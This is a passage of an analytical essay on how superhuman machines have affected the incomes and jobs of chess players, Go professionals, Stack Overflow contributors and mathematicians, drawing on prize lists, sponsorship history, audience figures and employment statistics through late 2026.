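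Viswanathan Anand, now FIDE's interim president, said that India, the United States and Cyprus had all shown strong interest in hosting the 2026 World Chess Championship match before it went to Geneva, according to IANS's *Gukesh to face challenger Sindarov in World Chess Championship match at Geneva* (2026). FIDE budgeted for the match to earn 80 percent more than it cost.

The richest match of all was an unofficial rematch between Fischer and Spassky in Yugoslavia in 1992, played for $5 million, or about $10 million in 2022 dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *Fischer Beats Spassky, Wins $5-Million Match* reported that Fischer took $3.35 million. Spassky was then barely among the world's hundred best players, and Fischer had not played for twenty years. Whoever put up the money could have hired stronger human players, so they were not paying for the best chess. It is therefore not obvious that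 machines that play better chess compete for that kind of money.

### Prize money below the title match

Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen tops chess earnings in 2025 with nearly $1.5 million* (2026) lists the year's 20 highest earners. Carlsen, who no longer plays for the classical world title, came first with $1,455,276, followed by Fabiano Caruana with $889,598. The tenth player won $349,955 and the twentieth $166,143. The top four took 43 percent of the top 20's combined winnings. Firstpost reports that 26 players passed $100,000, which it describes as a sharp rise on previous years. These figures are before expenses, and players pay for their own coaches and much of their travel.

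Some of this money is new. The chess event at the 2025 Esports World Cup in Riyadh had a prize pool of $1.5 million, a record for fast chess according to The Bridge's *How much prize money did Arjun Erigaisi win* (2025). Each of the 16 players was guaranteed at least $50,000. FIDE (2025) raised the combined prize fund of its Grand Swiss, a large open tournament, and the women's event held alongside it to a record $855,000. The Grand Chess Tour, a series for invited players, offers $2 million in 2026, including $350,000 at each of its two classical events. Its closest predecessor was a 1995 series of three tournaments, each with a prize fund of $122,000. Adjusted for inflation, each 2026 classical event offers about a third more.

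Some of that increase may only reflect a change in how organizers pay players. *Prize Money Details and Limitations*, a companion to Green's article, explains that stars used to make much of their money from appearance fees, which organizers often kept secret. In 1999 the Dutch tournament at Wijk aan Zee paid Kasparov 100,000 guilders to appear and 20,000 for winning. Appearance fees have since become less important, so prize lists leave out a larger share of a leading player's earnings in the 1990s than today.

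Prize totals for 2026 are lower so far, but they come from a different list from the one for 2025. On 19 November the World Chess list had Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu in front with $666,229, just ahead of Caruana with $664,326. Javokhir Sindarov had $589,061 and Carlsen $555,959. The list gives Carlsen's winnings as down 48 percent, which implies a 2025 total of about $1.07 million, nearly $400,000 less than Firstpost reported. Sindarov's implied 2025 total is less than half of Firstpost's figure. The 2026 totals also leave out the title match, which had not begun, and the December tournaments. The Bridge's *Gukesh, Humpy among four Indians in 2024 highest chess earners list* (2025) reports that Gukesh Dommaraju led the 2024 list with more than $1.57 million, in the year he won the title.

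Elite chess players seem to be doing well financially. The chess journalist André Schulz writes in ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026) that professionals once barely earned enough to live on and that most of the world's top players are now millionaires.

Players further down the rankings fare much worse. Nikita Vitiugov, England's highest-rated player, gave up professional chess in August 2026. He said that playing below a rating of 2700 was "not profitable", particularly for someone living in London. His rating was 2666, and World Chess' *'Below 2700, Chess Doesn't Pay'* places him well within the world's top hundred. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2666 should score about 45 percent against one rated 2700. So a small difference in strength separates those who can make a living by playing from those who can't, as Rosen's superstar theory would predict.

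The Austrian grandmaster Felix Blohberger also complained in January 2025 that nobody outside the top 30 could live from playing alone, which is roughly consistent with the 26 players above $100,000. According to Firstpost's *Chess dying out in Europe?* (2025), he blamed the cost of living in Europe, weak support from European governments, and prizes that had not risen for decades. A first prize that stayed the same from 1995 to 2025 lost more than half its value.

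In these reports, neither player blames engines. Vitiugov was 39, felt he had stopped improving, and disliked a calendar that rewards playing many games over preparing deeply for a few.

Both complaints fit Rogoff's claim about the second tier, but they don't establish it, because nobody has good figures for what such players earned in the 1970s. Chess did not pay well just before that. Mikhail Tal got $161 for winning the 1959 Candidates tournament, which decided who would challenge for the world title. Ten years later the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen complained that FIDE expected its title candidates to play as amateurs. Rogoff may well be right about the 1970s, when he was playing himself, but his claim depends on his memory.

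### Work that grew and work that shrank

The optimistic half of Rogoff's claim depends on teaching, and the arithmetic is plausible. A teacher who charges $100 an hour earns $100,000 a year from 1,000 lessons, or about 20 a week. Only 26 people won that much by playing in 2025. His "thousands" of teachers are harder to confirm. FIDE expects trainers' licences to bring in the same 50,000 each year from 2025 to 2027, which doesn't suggest rapid growth, though someone who teaches beginners in a primary school has little need for a FIDE licence.

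Chess.com grew from 250,000 members in 2008 to 25 million in 2018 and 93 million a few years later, according to *Internet Matching Technologies and the Geographic Distribution of Chess Skills* (Ellison and Young, 2022). That growth created jobs such as Green's, writing articles, player biographies and video scripts for the site full time. ChessBase sells thousands of hours of video lessons by masters and grandmasters. These jobs hardly existed in 1997, but they depend more on attracting an audience than on having a high rating.

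Blohberger thinks making videos is the best option for players below the elite. His own YouTube channel had 3,840 subscribers when he said so, probably too few to live on. Streaming is also a superstar market, so a grandmaster who can't live on tournament earnings has no particular reason to expect to do better there. Commentary employs even fewer people. The clearest example is David Howell, who was one rating point away from Vitiugov in the summer of 2026. World Chess writes that he appears to put commentating ahead of competing.

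Chess professionals mostly lost work in analysis. Before engines, an amateur who wanted to know whether a sacrifice was sound had to ask a stronger player or buy a book by one. A free program can now check this more accurately in seconds. Long tournament games used to stop overnight, while players' assistants analysed the unfinished positions. Organizers ended these adjournments in the 1990s, partly because computers had become good enough to do the analysis, and the assistants lost that paid work.

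Chess players still use human assistants to prepare for title matches. Gukesh's helpers for the 2024 match included Vincent Keymer, who came sixth on the 2025 prize list. Engines now evaluate the moves, so assistants look for sound moves that the opponent won't expect. They also play training games.

Printed encyclopaedias of chess openings cannot compete with ChessBase, which offers more than eight million games online and updates them weekly. But a database of human games would have hurt the encyclopaedias even if computers had never learned to play well, so cheap storage contributed as much to their decline as strong engines did. Books and courses that choose among openings and explain them still sell. In November 2026 ChessBase was advertising a new one by Michael Kotyk for €34.90.

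Nobody seems to have counted any of these jobs before and after the machines arrived. The direction of change is fairly clear for analysis and for online work, but the size is unknown for either. So Rogoff's claim that more people than ever make a living from chess is likely but unproved.

### What else changed in chess

The Soviet Union paid its leading chess players a stipend, and for decades most of the best players were Soviet. They didn't need prize money, so organizers had little reason to offer much, and Western professionals earned less as a result. When the Soviet state collapsed in 1991, its players had to earn their living from the same tournaments as everyone else. Ellison and Young found that the Soviet share of top players rose sharply around 1990 and then fell just as sharply. The arrival of many very strong players who needed income would have cut second-tier earnings in the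 1990s even without Deep Blue.

In 1993 Kasparov and his challenger Nigel Short left FIDE and played under their own association, and until 2006 the game had two rival world titles. The purse probably fell between 1990 and 1995 in large part because the money was divided between two championships. The losers of the 1972, 1978 and 1990 matches each received three eighths of the prize fund. Green lists $562,000 for Gata Kamsky, who lost to Karpov in the 1996 match for FIDE's title. If Kamsky also got three eighths, that fund was about $1.5 million, the same as Kasparov and Anand had shared the year before. Together the two matches would have paid about $3 million, the same as one match had paid in 1990, or about 15 percent less after inflation.

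The split can't explain why the purse never rose much above half its 1990 level after 2006, when chess had a single champion again. The end of the Cold War and of Kasparov and Karpov's rivalry may be enough to explain it, but the reluctance of sponsors that Rogoff described could also have had a lasting effect.

For players below the elite, the growth in competition probably matters more than anything that happened to the title. There were fewer than a hundred grandmasters in 1972, and there are now about two thousand. They also come from more countries. Ellison and Young compared how often two top players come from the same country with how often the distribution of the world's population would predict. The excess has declined fairly steadily over fifty years. Countries with more internet access also had more top players. Ellison and Young argue that people learn chess mainly by playing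 opponents of about their own strength, and the internet lets a talented child in a small town find one at any hour.

Engines presumably helped that child too, because a free program can point out every mistake. The growth in competition is therefore partly an effect of machines. The data don't separate the effect of engines from that of online opponents, because a country that gets the internet gets both in the same year. Ellison and Young also can't rule out other national changes that came with internet access, such as rising incomes.

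The pandemic and a popular Netflix drama about a chess prodigy brought millions of new players online in 2020. Any comparison between the 1990s and the 2020s includes the effects of that boom and of a return of government money, now mainly in Asia. Uzbekistan gave its Olympiad winners flats and cars in 2022, and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave Gukesh 50 million rupees, nearly $600,000, for winning the world title. A German player who won an individual gold medal at the 2024 Olympiad got €3,000. Two players of equal strength who use the same engine can therefore have very different incomes because of their nationality.

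### Professional Go

Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones, is a useful comparison because machines overtook its professionals suddenly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Few experts had expected a computer to win so soon. If superhuman machines reduce professionals' earnings, Go incomes should have started falling after 2016 in all three countries where the game is a substantial profession.

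Newspapers pay for Japan's main Go titles. In 2014, two years before AlphaGo, the seven major titles paid winners about 153 million yen in total, according to *Title Holders* (2014) from the Nihon Ki-in, the larger of the country's professional associations. The largest prizes were 45 million yen for the Kisei, 33 million for the Meijin and 32 million for the Honinbo.

The Honinbo, the oldest of these titles, has suffered the most visible loss. In 2023 its organizers cut the winner's prize by 70 percent, to less than 10 million yen, and shortened the final to five games, according to *Honinbo Squeezed* (2023), a discussion on a Go forum. Nihon Ki-in's *2024年度事業報告*, its annual report for the year to March 2025, lists the same newspapers and newspaper groups as sponsors of all seven titles as in 2014, including the Mainichi for the Honinbo. Smaller events have moved towards other companies.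 A hospital group has taken over the women's Meijin from the Sankei newspaper, and a railway and a credit card company sponsor a new women's league.

Go prizes were stagnant well before AlphaGo. The Honinbo winner got 32 million yen in both 2003 and 2014. The women's Meijin paid 5.1 million yen in 2006, according to Nihon Ki-in's *Yamashita takes commanding lead in 30th Kisei title match*, and the same amount in 2014.

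In *Japan's dire straits* (2022), John Fairbairn, who has written several books on the history of Japanese tournaments, dates the decline even earlier. Professionals used to supplement their game fees by hosting Go afternoons for company staff or playing with rich patrons, but he says this work had been declining since about 1980. In 2001 the Nihon Ki-in, short of cash, cut some game fees by 70 percent. Two years later it abolished the tournament that had guaranteed every professional regular paid games. Fairbairn, citing the figure from memory, thinks that fewer than a tenth of Japanese professionals can live from tournaments alone.

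More recent lists show how steeply earnings fall below the top players. The 2021 figures come from the same discussion, and the 2024 figures come from *Japanese pro earnings 2024* (Fairbairn, 2025).

| Rank in Japan | Prize money and fees, 2021 | Prize money and fees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 134 million yen | 122 million yen |
| 2nd | 44 million yen | 57 million yen |
| 5th | 31 million yen | 20 million yen |
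| 10th | 11 million yen | 9.8 million yen |

Japanese prices rose by about 9 percent between those years, so earnings for first and tenth place each fell by roughly a sixth in real terms. The tenth-highest-earning Go professional in Japan made about as much as a moderately successful office worker. But a single strong or weak season can change any of these figures, and both years come after AlphaGo, so they don't show how earnings compare with those before it.

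The number of professionals is a poor measure of demand, because the associations decide how many to admit. Japan had about 440 active Go professionals in early 2022, with an average age of almost 45, and each played about 23 games a year. The Nihon Ki-in admitted seven new professionals for 2025. Twenty-seven candidates competed for two places in its main winter examination, so young people were evidently still trying to turn professional.

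The clearest trouble is among the amateurs who pay for lessons, magazines and memberships. In the year to March 2023, the Nihon Ki-in lost 124 million yen on its ordinary activities, up from 96 million the year before, and income from members fell by 6 percent. It has closed its weekly newspaper, and the website that replaced it closed in March 2025 because too few people subscribed. Its Go centre in central Tokyo lost about a tenth of its visitors in a year. The annual report attributes this to the ageing of its customers, which the Nihon Ki-in sees no way of stopping. But demand for teaching has recovered since the pandemic. Bookings for professionals to teach, lecture or referee rose from 78 to 101 in a year, and 29 professionals taught university courses.

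DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, visited the Nihon Ki-in in November 2024 and played a commemorative game. The association reports that it made contact with new sponsors at the reception afterwards.

Korean Go professionals earned more. In 2021, five years after AlphaGo, Shin Jin-seo won about $1.3 million, the second player $657,000 and the tenth $118,000. Min reports in *Lee Sedol "Go Prize Money 8 Billion Won... Now It's Much Less"* that Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, put his winnings from a 24-year career at 8 billion won. At the exchange rate of the time, Shin earned almost a fifth of that in one year, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in top players' earnings.

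Much of Shin's income came from China, whose team league hires foreign stars. Fairbairn writes that the Chinese league is the largest source of income for many leading Korean players. There is little other evidence about China, and Fairbairn worried in 2022 that sponsors there might fail along with the property developer Evergrande. But Chinese clubs were paying large sums for human players when anyone could download a program that would beat them all. Japan's troubles seem to have mostly domestic causes, and they began long before 2016.

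### What the machines probably caused

Engines almost certainly destroyed most of the market for routine chess analysis. Buyers switched to using engines directly, and nothing else explains why they stopped paying for analysis. Demand for performers held up much better, at least for the elite. The chess record therefore supports, within a single profession, Häggström's distinction between instrumental demand, such as the demand for analysis, and demand for the performer.

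Engines probably also contributed indirectly to the squeeze on second-tier players. Few people had ever paid much to watch a 2666-rated grandmaster, and nobody stopped because a phone plays better. But if cheap training helped produce many more strong players, more of them had to share the same prizes. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts a similar squeeze when machines take over expert tasks. The available data can't show how much of the squeeze came from engines and how much from the internet and the end of the Soviet Union.

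Chess might also have grown faster without the machines. Green's comparisons with other games suggest that it did fall behind. From 1972 to 2000, the top chess earner each year often won about as much as the winner of the World Series of Poker main event. In 2021 the poker champion won $8 million and Carlsen won $1.8 million. Fischer earned nearly as much from his 1972 title match as the best-paid baseball player earned that year, and no chess player has come so close since. But poker players put up their own prize money, and baseball teams have television contracts that chess never had. Board games can also fall behind for reasons other than machines, since Japanese Go professionals were already losing ground in the decades before the first superhuman Go program appeared in 2016.

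## Audiences, sponsors and press coverage

A machine can reduce an expert's income without taking any of her customers. Leading chess players live mostly on money from sponsors, who pay to reach an audience. If the audience switched to watching machines play each other, the sponsors would presumably follow, and prizes would shrink even if no engine ever entered a human tournament. Public attention also brings in new players, such as children who take up chess after seeing a match on television.

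Public support can follow corporate sponsorship. In 1995 New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani invited Kasparov and Anand to play their title match there, and the organizers dropped their plan to hold it in Cologne. Luchan writes in *Kasparov versus Anand 1995 World Chess Championship Match* that recent chess events in the city had impressed Giuliani, including a tournament that the chip maker Intel had paid for.

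### Sponsors before and after Deep Blue

Rogoff writes that sponsors balked after 1997 because the computer seemed to be the real champion, but he names none of them. Chess was certainly losing sponsors, but the losses began before 1997. The Spectator (1995) reported in August that the Lloyds tournament and the British championship had both lost their backers, though Intel and others were putting large new sums into the game. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported in November that two deadlines had passed without a formal bid to host FIDE's title match between Karpov and Kamsky.

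Intel's withdrawal is the best-documented case. Intel had been the main sponsor of Kasparov and Short's breakaway Professional Chess Association (PCA). Crowther (1996) reported in the online newsletter *The Week in Chess 67* on 21 January that Intel would not renew the contract. He had heard that Intel's European branch slightly favoured renewing and its American branch was slightly against. He thought Kasparov's decision to play Deep Blue in February might have tipped the balance, along with changes at FIDE that made a reunited title unlikely. Kasparov disputes this and says Intel pulled out in November 1995, before planning for the Deep Blue match began.

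In either account, Intel left before Kasparov had lost a game to Deep Blue, and more than a year before he lost a match. If Intel did withdraw its money because of Deep Blue, it was probably because IBM owned the machine. Intel had sponsored Kasparov's match in London against the program Fritz, so it did not object to computer opponents as such.

The PCA did not survive long after Intel stopped sponsoring it. The Spectator (1996) wrote that by June 1996 the PCA had announced no plans for its next championship, while FIDE had found more than $1 million for Karpov and Kamsky. Faxon (2005) claimed in a forum post, without giving a source, that Intel's departure cut the money available to professionals roughly in half.

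Sponsors were scarce in the years after Deep Blue's victory. The Independent reported in 1999 that a match between Kasparov and Alexei Shirov, due in October 1998, had fallen through when its organizing body collapsed. In *Garry Kasparov*, Greengard (2002) recalled that cities had once bid more than $4 million for the title match, and wrote that finding a host was now "like trying to give away a landmine". In 2003 the London company that owned the rights to a match between Kramnik and Peter Leko cancelled the match because it could not find a sponsor for the $1 million purse.

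So Rogoff is right that money was hard to find, but people at the time gave other explanations. Greengard's history is mostly about feuds between Kasparov, his fellow grandmasters and FIDE. The Independent mentioned the war in Iraq and quarrels over money in its report on the Kramnik–Leko match, which was meant to help reunite the two rival titles. Companies also had an obvious reason, unrelated to computers, to hesitate before sponsoring one of two world champions.

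One comparison does favour Rogoff. In February 2003 Kasparov drew a match against a program before a standing-room audience, and FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference* (2003) put the prize money at a million dollars. Kramnik and Leko could not attract the same sum for their match that year. Sponsors apparently found a match against a machine easier to sell than one between two people. But much of the attraction was Kasparov himself, and nobody yet knew whether the human or the machine would win.

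The press had been just as keen on the earlier contests. Crowther (1996) reported in *The Week in Chess 71* that during the 1996 match, all four British broadsheets ran large features and IBM's website received more than five million hits in a weekend. He thought the publicity helped Kasparov even more than IBM. For the 1997 rematch, IBM set up a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300, according to the eyewitness account *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*.

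IBM then gave up the attention it had won. In October, Keene's *Blue funk* (1997) reported that the company had refused Kasparov another match and was using the machine on financial and medical data. Few people who followed chess thought Kasparov had lost his claim to the championship, and Weeks, in *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, calls that idea "undoubtedly a minority opinion". Sponsors may have known less about chess and been easier to persuade that he had. ChessTech's *Deep Blue anniversary quasi unnoticed* (2022), an article about how few people remembered the match 25 years later, repeats the claim that sponsors' interest suffered but gives no evidence.

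### Who pays for chess now

The world championship match now attracts sponsors that sell AI. Google was the title sponsor in 2024, and FIDE's *Google announced as Title Sponsor of World Chess Championship 2024* quotes the company describing chess as a proving ground for AI. Salesforce, a business software company, followed in 2026 as what FIDE (2026) calls the championship's "official AI partner". These sponsorships are evidence that the superiority of machines has not made human champions unattractive to sponsors, even to companies that sell AI.

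FIDE's contract with Salesforce is worth $9 million over three years. In an interview by Shah in *The FIDE World Championship Match 2026 venue and sponsor revealed*, FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, calls it by far the largest the federation has signed with a private entity. The contract covers the 2026 and 2028 title matches, the 2027 women's match, and a good deal of software and publicity work. It does not cover all the costs of the 2026 match, so the investment company Freedom Holding contributes about as much as Salesforce.

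Timur Turlov, the billionaire who heads Freedom, became FIDE's president in September 2026, with Anand as his deputy. His company's spending is stronger evidence that Turlov loves chess than that the audience is worth that much to an advertiser. Much of the other money in top-level chess also comes from wealthy backers. The American philanthropist Rex Sinquefield supports the Grand Chess Tour, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund pays for the Esports World Cup.

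These two backers scheduled events for the same dates in August 2026, after several leading players had signed contracts to appear at both. Front Office Sports' *The Planet's Best Chess Players Are Having Their LIV Golf Moment* (2026) quotes the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who expected to have to breach one of his contracts. Demand for the best human players is evidently strong, but patrons can create it even without a large audience, and can also withdraw it.

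### Watching and playing

The 2021 title match in Dubai peaked at 613,000 simultaneous viewers and drew 12.6 million hours of viewing in total, according to Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021). The 2023 match, which Carlsen chose not to play, peaked at 572,000.

Engines have their own championships, with much stronger play, but figures for their audiences are hard to find. Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024* (2024) ranks events by peak viewers and puts the human matches of 2021 and 2023 first and second. Unless the ranking omits engine events altogether, none of them had reached 572,000 peak viewers, and they probably drew far fewer.

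Broadcasts of human chess use computers to help viewers. In 1997, spectators in New York could already compare the commentators' opinions with analysis from the chess program Fritz. The broadcast of the 2026 match in Geneva has commentary by three grandmasters, along with a move predictor and estimates of each player's winning chances (ChessBase, *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match*, 2026).

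Far more people play chess than watch it. According to *Chess is booming* (Averre, Newsweek, 2026), Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million members in November 2026. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day.

The number of accounts overstates the number of players, since one person can open several and many people stop playing. Anand says most of the new fans play a couple of games a day on their phones. If an active player averages two games a day, about 30 million people would be enough to produce all 2.8 billion games, because each game needs two players. Even by this estimate, many people still play chess although computers play it better.

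Averre credits the boom to smartphones, the pandemic and the Netflix drama *The Queen's Gambit*, which came out in October 2020 and ranked first in 63 countries. They can't account for all of the growth, which had begun long before. Membership had reached 93 million by 2022, so about three quarters of the accounts added since June 2020 came after that, when most lockdowns were over and the series was no longer new.

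The figures show that chess grew enormously after everyone knew that machines played it better. They don't establish that engines helped, although Rogoff thought in 2012 that computer programs and online play had attracted young people. Some later newcomers surely came because of earlier ones, through friends or popular streamers, so nobody can divide the growth neatly between causes.

Hardly any of this growth automatically benefits professional players. Averre writes that few games are "so globally popular yet so commercially underdeveloped". Anand says that many new fans have never been inside a chess club and that hardly any of them buy books, which removes two of the ways strong players used to earn money from amateurs. Turlov thinks that broadcasts bore casual players because they can't follow what is happening. FIDE and Salesforce cite more than 800 million fans, but the record peak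 audience is less than a thousandth of that.

Audience figures are therefore more useful for ruling out a general loss of public interest as the cause of low earnings than for predicting what anyone earns. Grandmasters just below the elite struggle to make a living even though more people play chess than ever. And if viewers all watch the same few stars, as Rosen's theory predicts, a larger audience does not help the fiftieth-best player.

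### Mathematics in the news

There are many impressions of how much attention mathematics now gets, but hardly any measurements. Dahlgren writes in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* (2026) that the subject has "never received this much attention (and funding)" and that people outside it have become interested in topics as technical as class field theory, but gives no figures for either claim. A proper test would count articles and searches over several years and record whether each article credits a model, a company or a person. Nobody appears to have published such a count for 2026.

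Individual articles show why the counting would be difficult. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, a long report in Scientific American, Howlett (2026) credits Anthropic's model Claude Fable with disproving the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and ChatGPT with solving two other problems. But for the Navier–Stokes problem, he writes that mathematicians used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The article opens with Terence Tao, whom Howlett calls the field's only true celebrity, but Tao was on stage to talk about AI.

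Scientific American's headline on the May result named OpenAI, and Quanta Magazine's on the Navier–Stokes proof named AI, but neither named a mathematician. Two headlines are too few to show that the press favours machines, and without a similar sample from earlier years, we can't tell whether headlines used to name mathematicians more often.

Coverage of human results could also fall even if interest in humans did not. By Pagel's count, all the solutions to famous problems in 2026 involved AI, so reporters had no purely human ones to write about.

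Dahlgren expects mathematics to benefit as chess did after Deep Blue, but the timing in chess is a reason for caution. The press came in 1996 and 1997 to cover a contest whose outcome was uncertain, and IBM ended the contest within months. The large growth in players came more than a decade later, through the internet and phones. Mathematics has no obvious equivalent of a quick game on a phone, and interest in AI proofs may fade once they become routine.

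Mathematicians also depend more on the attention of other mathematicians than on that of the public. Howlett writes that a few months earlier, any one of the summer's results would have won a young mathematician a prestigious publication and a tenure-track job. If a model gets the credit, no young mathematician gets that start, even at a university that doesn't intend to replace anyone with software. Dahlgren quotes Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who predicted in May that the era of having one's name forever attached to a theorem may soon end.

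### Questions to Stack Overflow

Attention can move quickly when people only want a result, as it did on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) counted between 240,000 and 280,000 new posts a month from September 2021 to January 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and from April 2023 the monthly count stayed below 180,000.

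Programmers might have been posting less for reasons other than ChatGPT, so *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT seemed a poorer substitute: its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two sites for mathematics questions. That choice already looks dated. Relative to those sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16 percent in roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate of a 25 percent fall within six months.

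Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The total also shrank over that period, and if it fell by more than about 72 percent, people were asking fewer advanced questions too.

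A fall of that size did happen on a smaller site in the same network, Ethereum Stack Exchange, which is for developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain. It received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025. The median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) also found that the most experienced members' share of accepted answers fell from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022. Most of those experts had therefore stopped contributing before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

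People also still ask each other for help in some online communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in the Reddit communities it examined, although an earlier study had found an 8.3 percent drop in advice communities on Reddit. Han and colleagues suggest that sites built around social contact hold up better than those that mainly supply answers.

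Stack Overflow's volunteers earn reputation points for their answers, not wages, so the site's traffic is weak evidence about programmers' pay. With fewer questions to answer, they have fewer chances to build a public reputation, which might have helped some of them find work. Their old answers still had commercial value in 2024, when OpenAI formed a partnership with Stack Overflow to use them in its models.

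## Jobs, pay and funding of mathematicians

Unlike Stack Overflow's volunteers, most mathematicians draw a salary. By early December 2026 there was little sign that AI had put many of them out of work or reduced their pay, but many younger mathematicians expect it to. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. When asked how the last couple of months had changed people's chances of staying in academic mathematics, 69.9 percent answered that they had become less likely to stay.

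Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, takes the answers as a sign that the field is dying. Only 9 percent had become more likely to stay. Asked about tenure-track jobs, which lead to permanent posts, 76 percent expected AI to make them harder to get and 7 percent expected the opposite. But the main question didn't ask how much anyone's likelihood of staying had changed, so a student who went from 95 percent sure of staying to 90 percent counts the same as one who went from 95 to 5.

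Brandenberger and colleagues stress that the survey is also informal. They sent it round through email lists and word of mouth, and worried people were probably more likely to fill it in. But nearly all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and all the answers came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood in December could well be worse.

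A few small losses have already happened. Of the 181 respondents who said how they pay for an AI subscription, 62 percent cover at least part of the cost themselves. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17 percent of respondents use the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT. A subscription at that price would take 6 percent of a $40,000 salary. DeepTech assumes these respondents pay from their stipends, though a department or supervisor probably pays for some of them.

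Mathematicians may also be losing tutoring work. In the spring 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the Harvard postdoc Ashvin Swaminathan, who gets far fewer tutoring requests than he used to and blames AI. This is one person's experience, but private tutoring has no annual budget to protect it, so a fall in paid demand for mathematicians might well show up there first.

### Where mathematicians' pay comes from

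In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker calls it "no secret" that most universities employ many mathematicians mainly because many undergraduates take mathematics. Research strongly affects who gets these jobs but has much less effect on how many there are. Public grants pay for further research time and for many postdocs, and companies hire mathematicians for applied work.

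NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* gives the most recent official US figures on new doctorates, for 2024. They are a baseline from before AI could do much research.

| New US doctorates, 2024 | Mathematics | Applied mathematics | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting their plans | 811 | 425 | 597 |
| Going to a postdoc | 40.7% | 34.1% | 23.3% |
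| Going to another job | 27.4% | 38.4% | 53.1% |
| Still looking for work or study | 29.6% | 26.1% | 22.3% |
| *Of those going to another job:* | | | |
| In universities and colleges | 61.7% | 34.4% | 29.3% |
| In industry or business | 27.5% | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| Mainly teaching | 57.1% | 28.9% | 16.5% |
| Mainly research and development | 25.0% | 47.8% | 59.5% |

The percentages imply that only about 43 of the 811 people in the mathematics column went straight into a tenure-track post. Mathematicians usually do a postdoc or two first, so an academic career was already slow and uncertain. Few of those who didn't get one ended up without work, though. AMS's *Mathematical and Statistical Sciences Annual Survey* (2019) counted 1,957 new doctorates in 2016–17 and put unemployment among them at 4 to 5 percent. The share still looking in the NCSES data is much higher, largely because NCSES asks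 people around the time they graduate.

These statistics are published slowly. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) published its figures for 2016–17 in August 2019, so national headcounts and salaries for late 2026 may be a year or two away. Graduate admissions can't show much yet either. American departments mostly take applications around December and January for the following autumn, so the students who started in 2026 applied months before an AI disproved Erdős's conjecture in May. The first applicants who have seen this year's results are applying now.

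### Vacancies

Universities were still advertising posts in mathematics after the autumn's proofs. The National Association of Mathematicians' *Job announcements* (2026) lists an assistant professorship at Boston University, posted on 30 October, with an expected salary of $120,000 to $140,000 a year. The University of the Pacific advertised a tenure-track post in statistics on 26 October. These two advertisements show only that hiring has not stopped, and a count of all this autumn's vacancies in mathematics is hard to find.

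Such a count should be feasible by now, because one exists for linguistics. In *Job market update, fall 2026*, Deal (2026) counted the professor-track jobs posted between 1 July and 15 November, which covers the busiest part of the American hiring season. The start of the academic year was the third worst on record, slightly better than the previous year's, and part of a ten-year decline.

Hiring was falling in other fields too. The American Historical Association (AHA) listed 425 jobs in 2024–25, 16 percent fewer than the year before, and advertisements for tenured and tenure-track posts fell by 20 percent. Economics departments surveyed by the American Economic Association (AEA (2025)) hired an average of 0.81 assistant professors each in 2023–24 and 0.69 in 2024–25, and expected to hire 0.52 in 2025–26. That would be a fall of more than a third in two years.

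The declines in history and economics came before AI had solved any famous problem in mathematics. If mathematics vacancies have fallen this autumn, much of the fall might have happened anyway, and only the part that exceeds the declines in other departments could plausibly be due to AI proofs. That comparison is imperfect, because language models may also affect demand for linguists.

Student numbers are another confounder. If teaching pays for most posts, a department that loses undergraduates will lose professors, however good its research is. A mathematics professor who commented on Bessis's essay blamed the falling demand for college much more on the shrinking number of young people than on AI. Comparing enrolments in mathematics courses with overall enrolments would help to separate the effect of AI from that of demographics.

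### Research grants

Public money for research has fallen sharply in the United States, mostly for reasons unrelated to theorem-proving machines. According to a Nature report summarized in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), the National Science Foundation (NSF), the country's main funder of basic science, was on course in August to award about 6,100 new grants in the fiscal year ending in September 2026. That is about 30 percent fewer than the year before, 46 percent below the average for 2021–24, and the lowest number since the early 1980s.

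Wen gives two main causes of the fall. NSF put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its core programmes could not use. It also began to pay most grants in full at the start. Under the old system, a three-year grant of $100,000 a year took $100,000 from the first year's budget. It now takes the full $300,000, so the same money covers a third as many new grants. NSF owes nothing more on that grant in later years, so part of the fall should eventually reverse.

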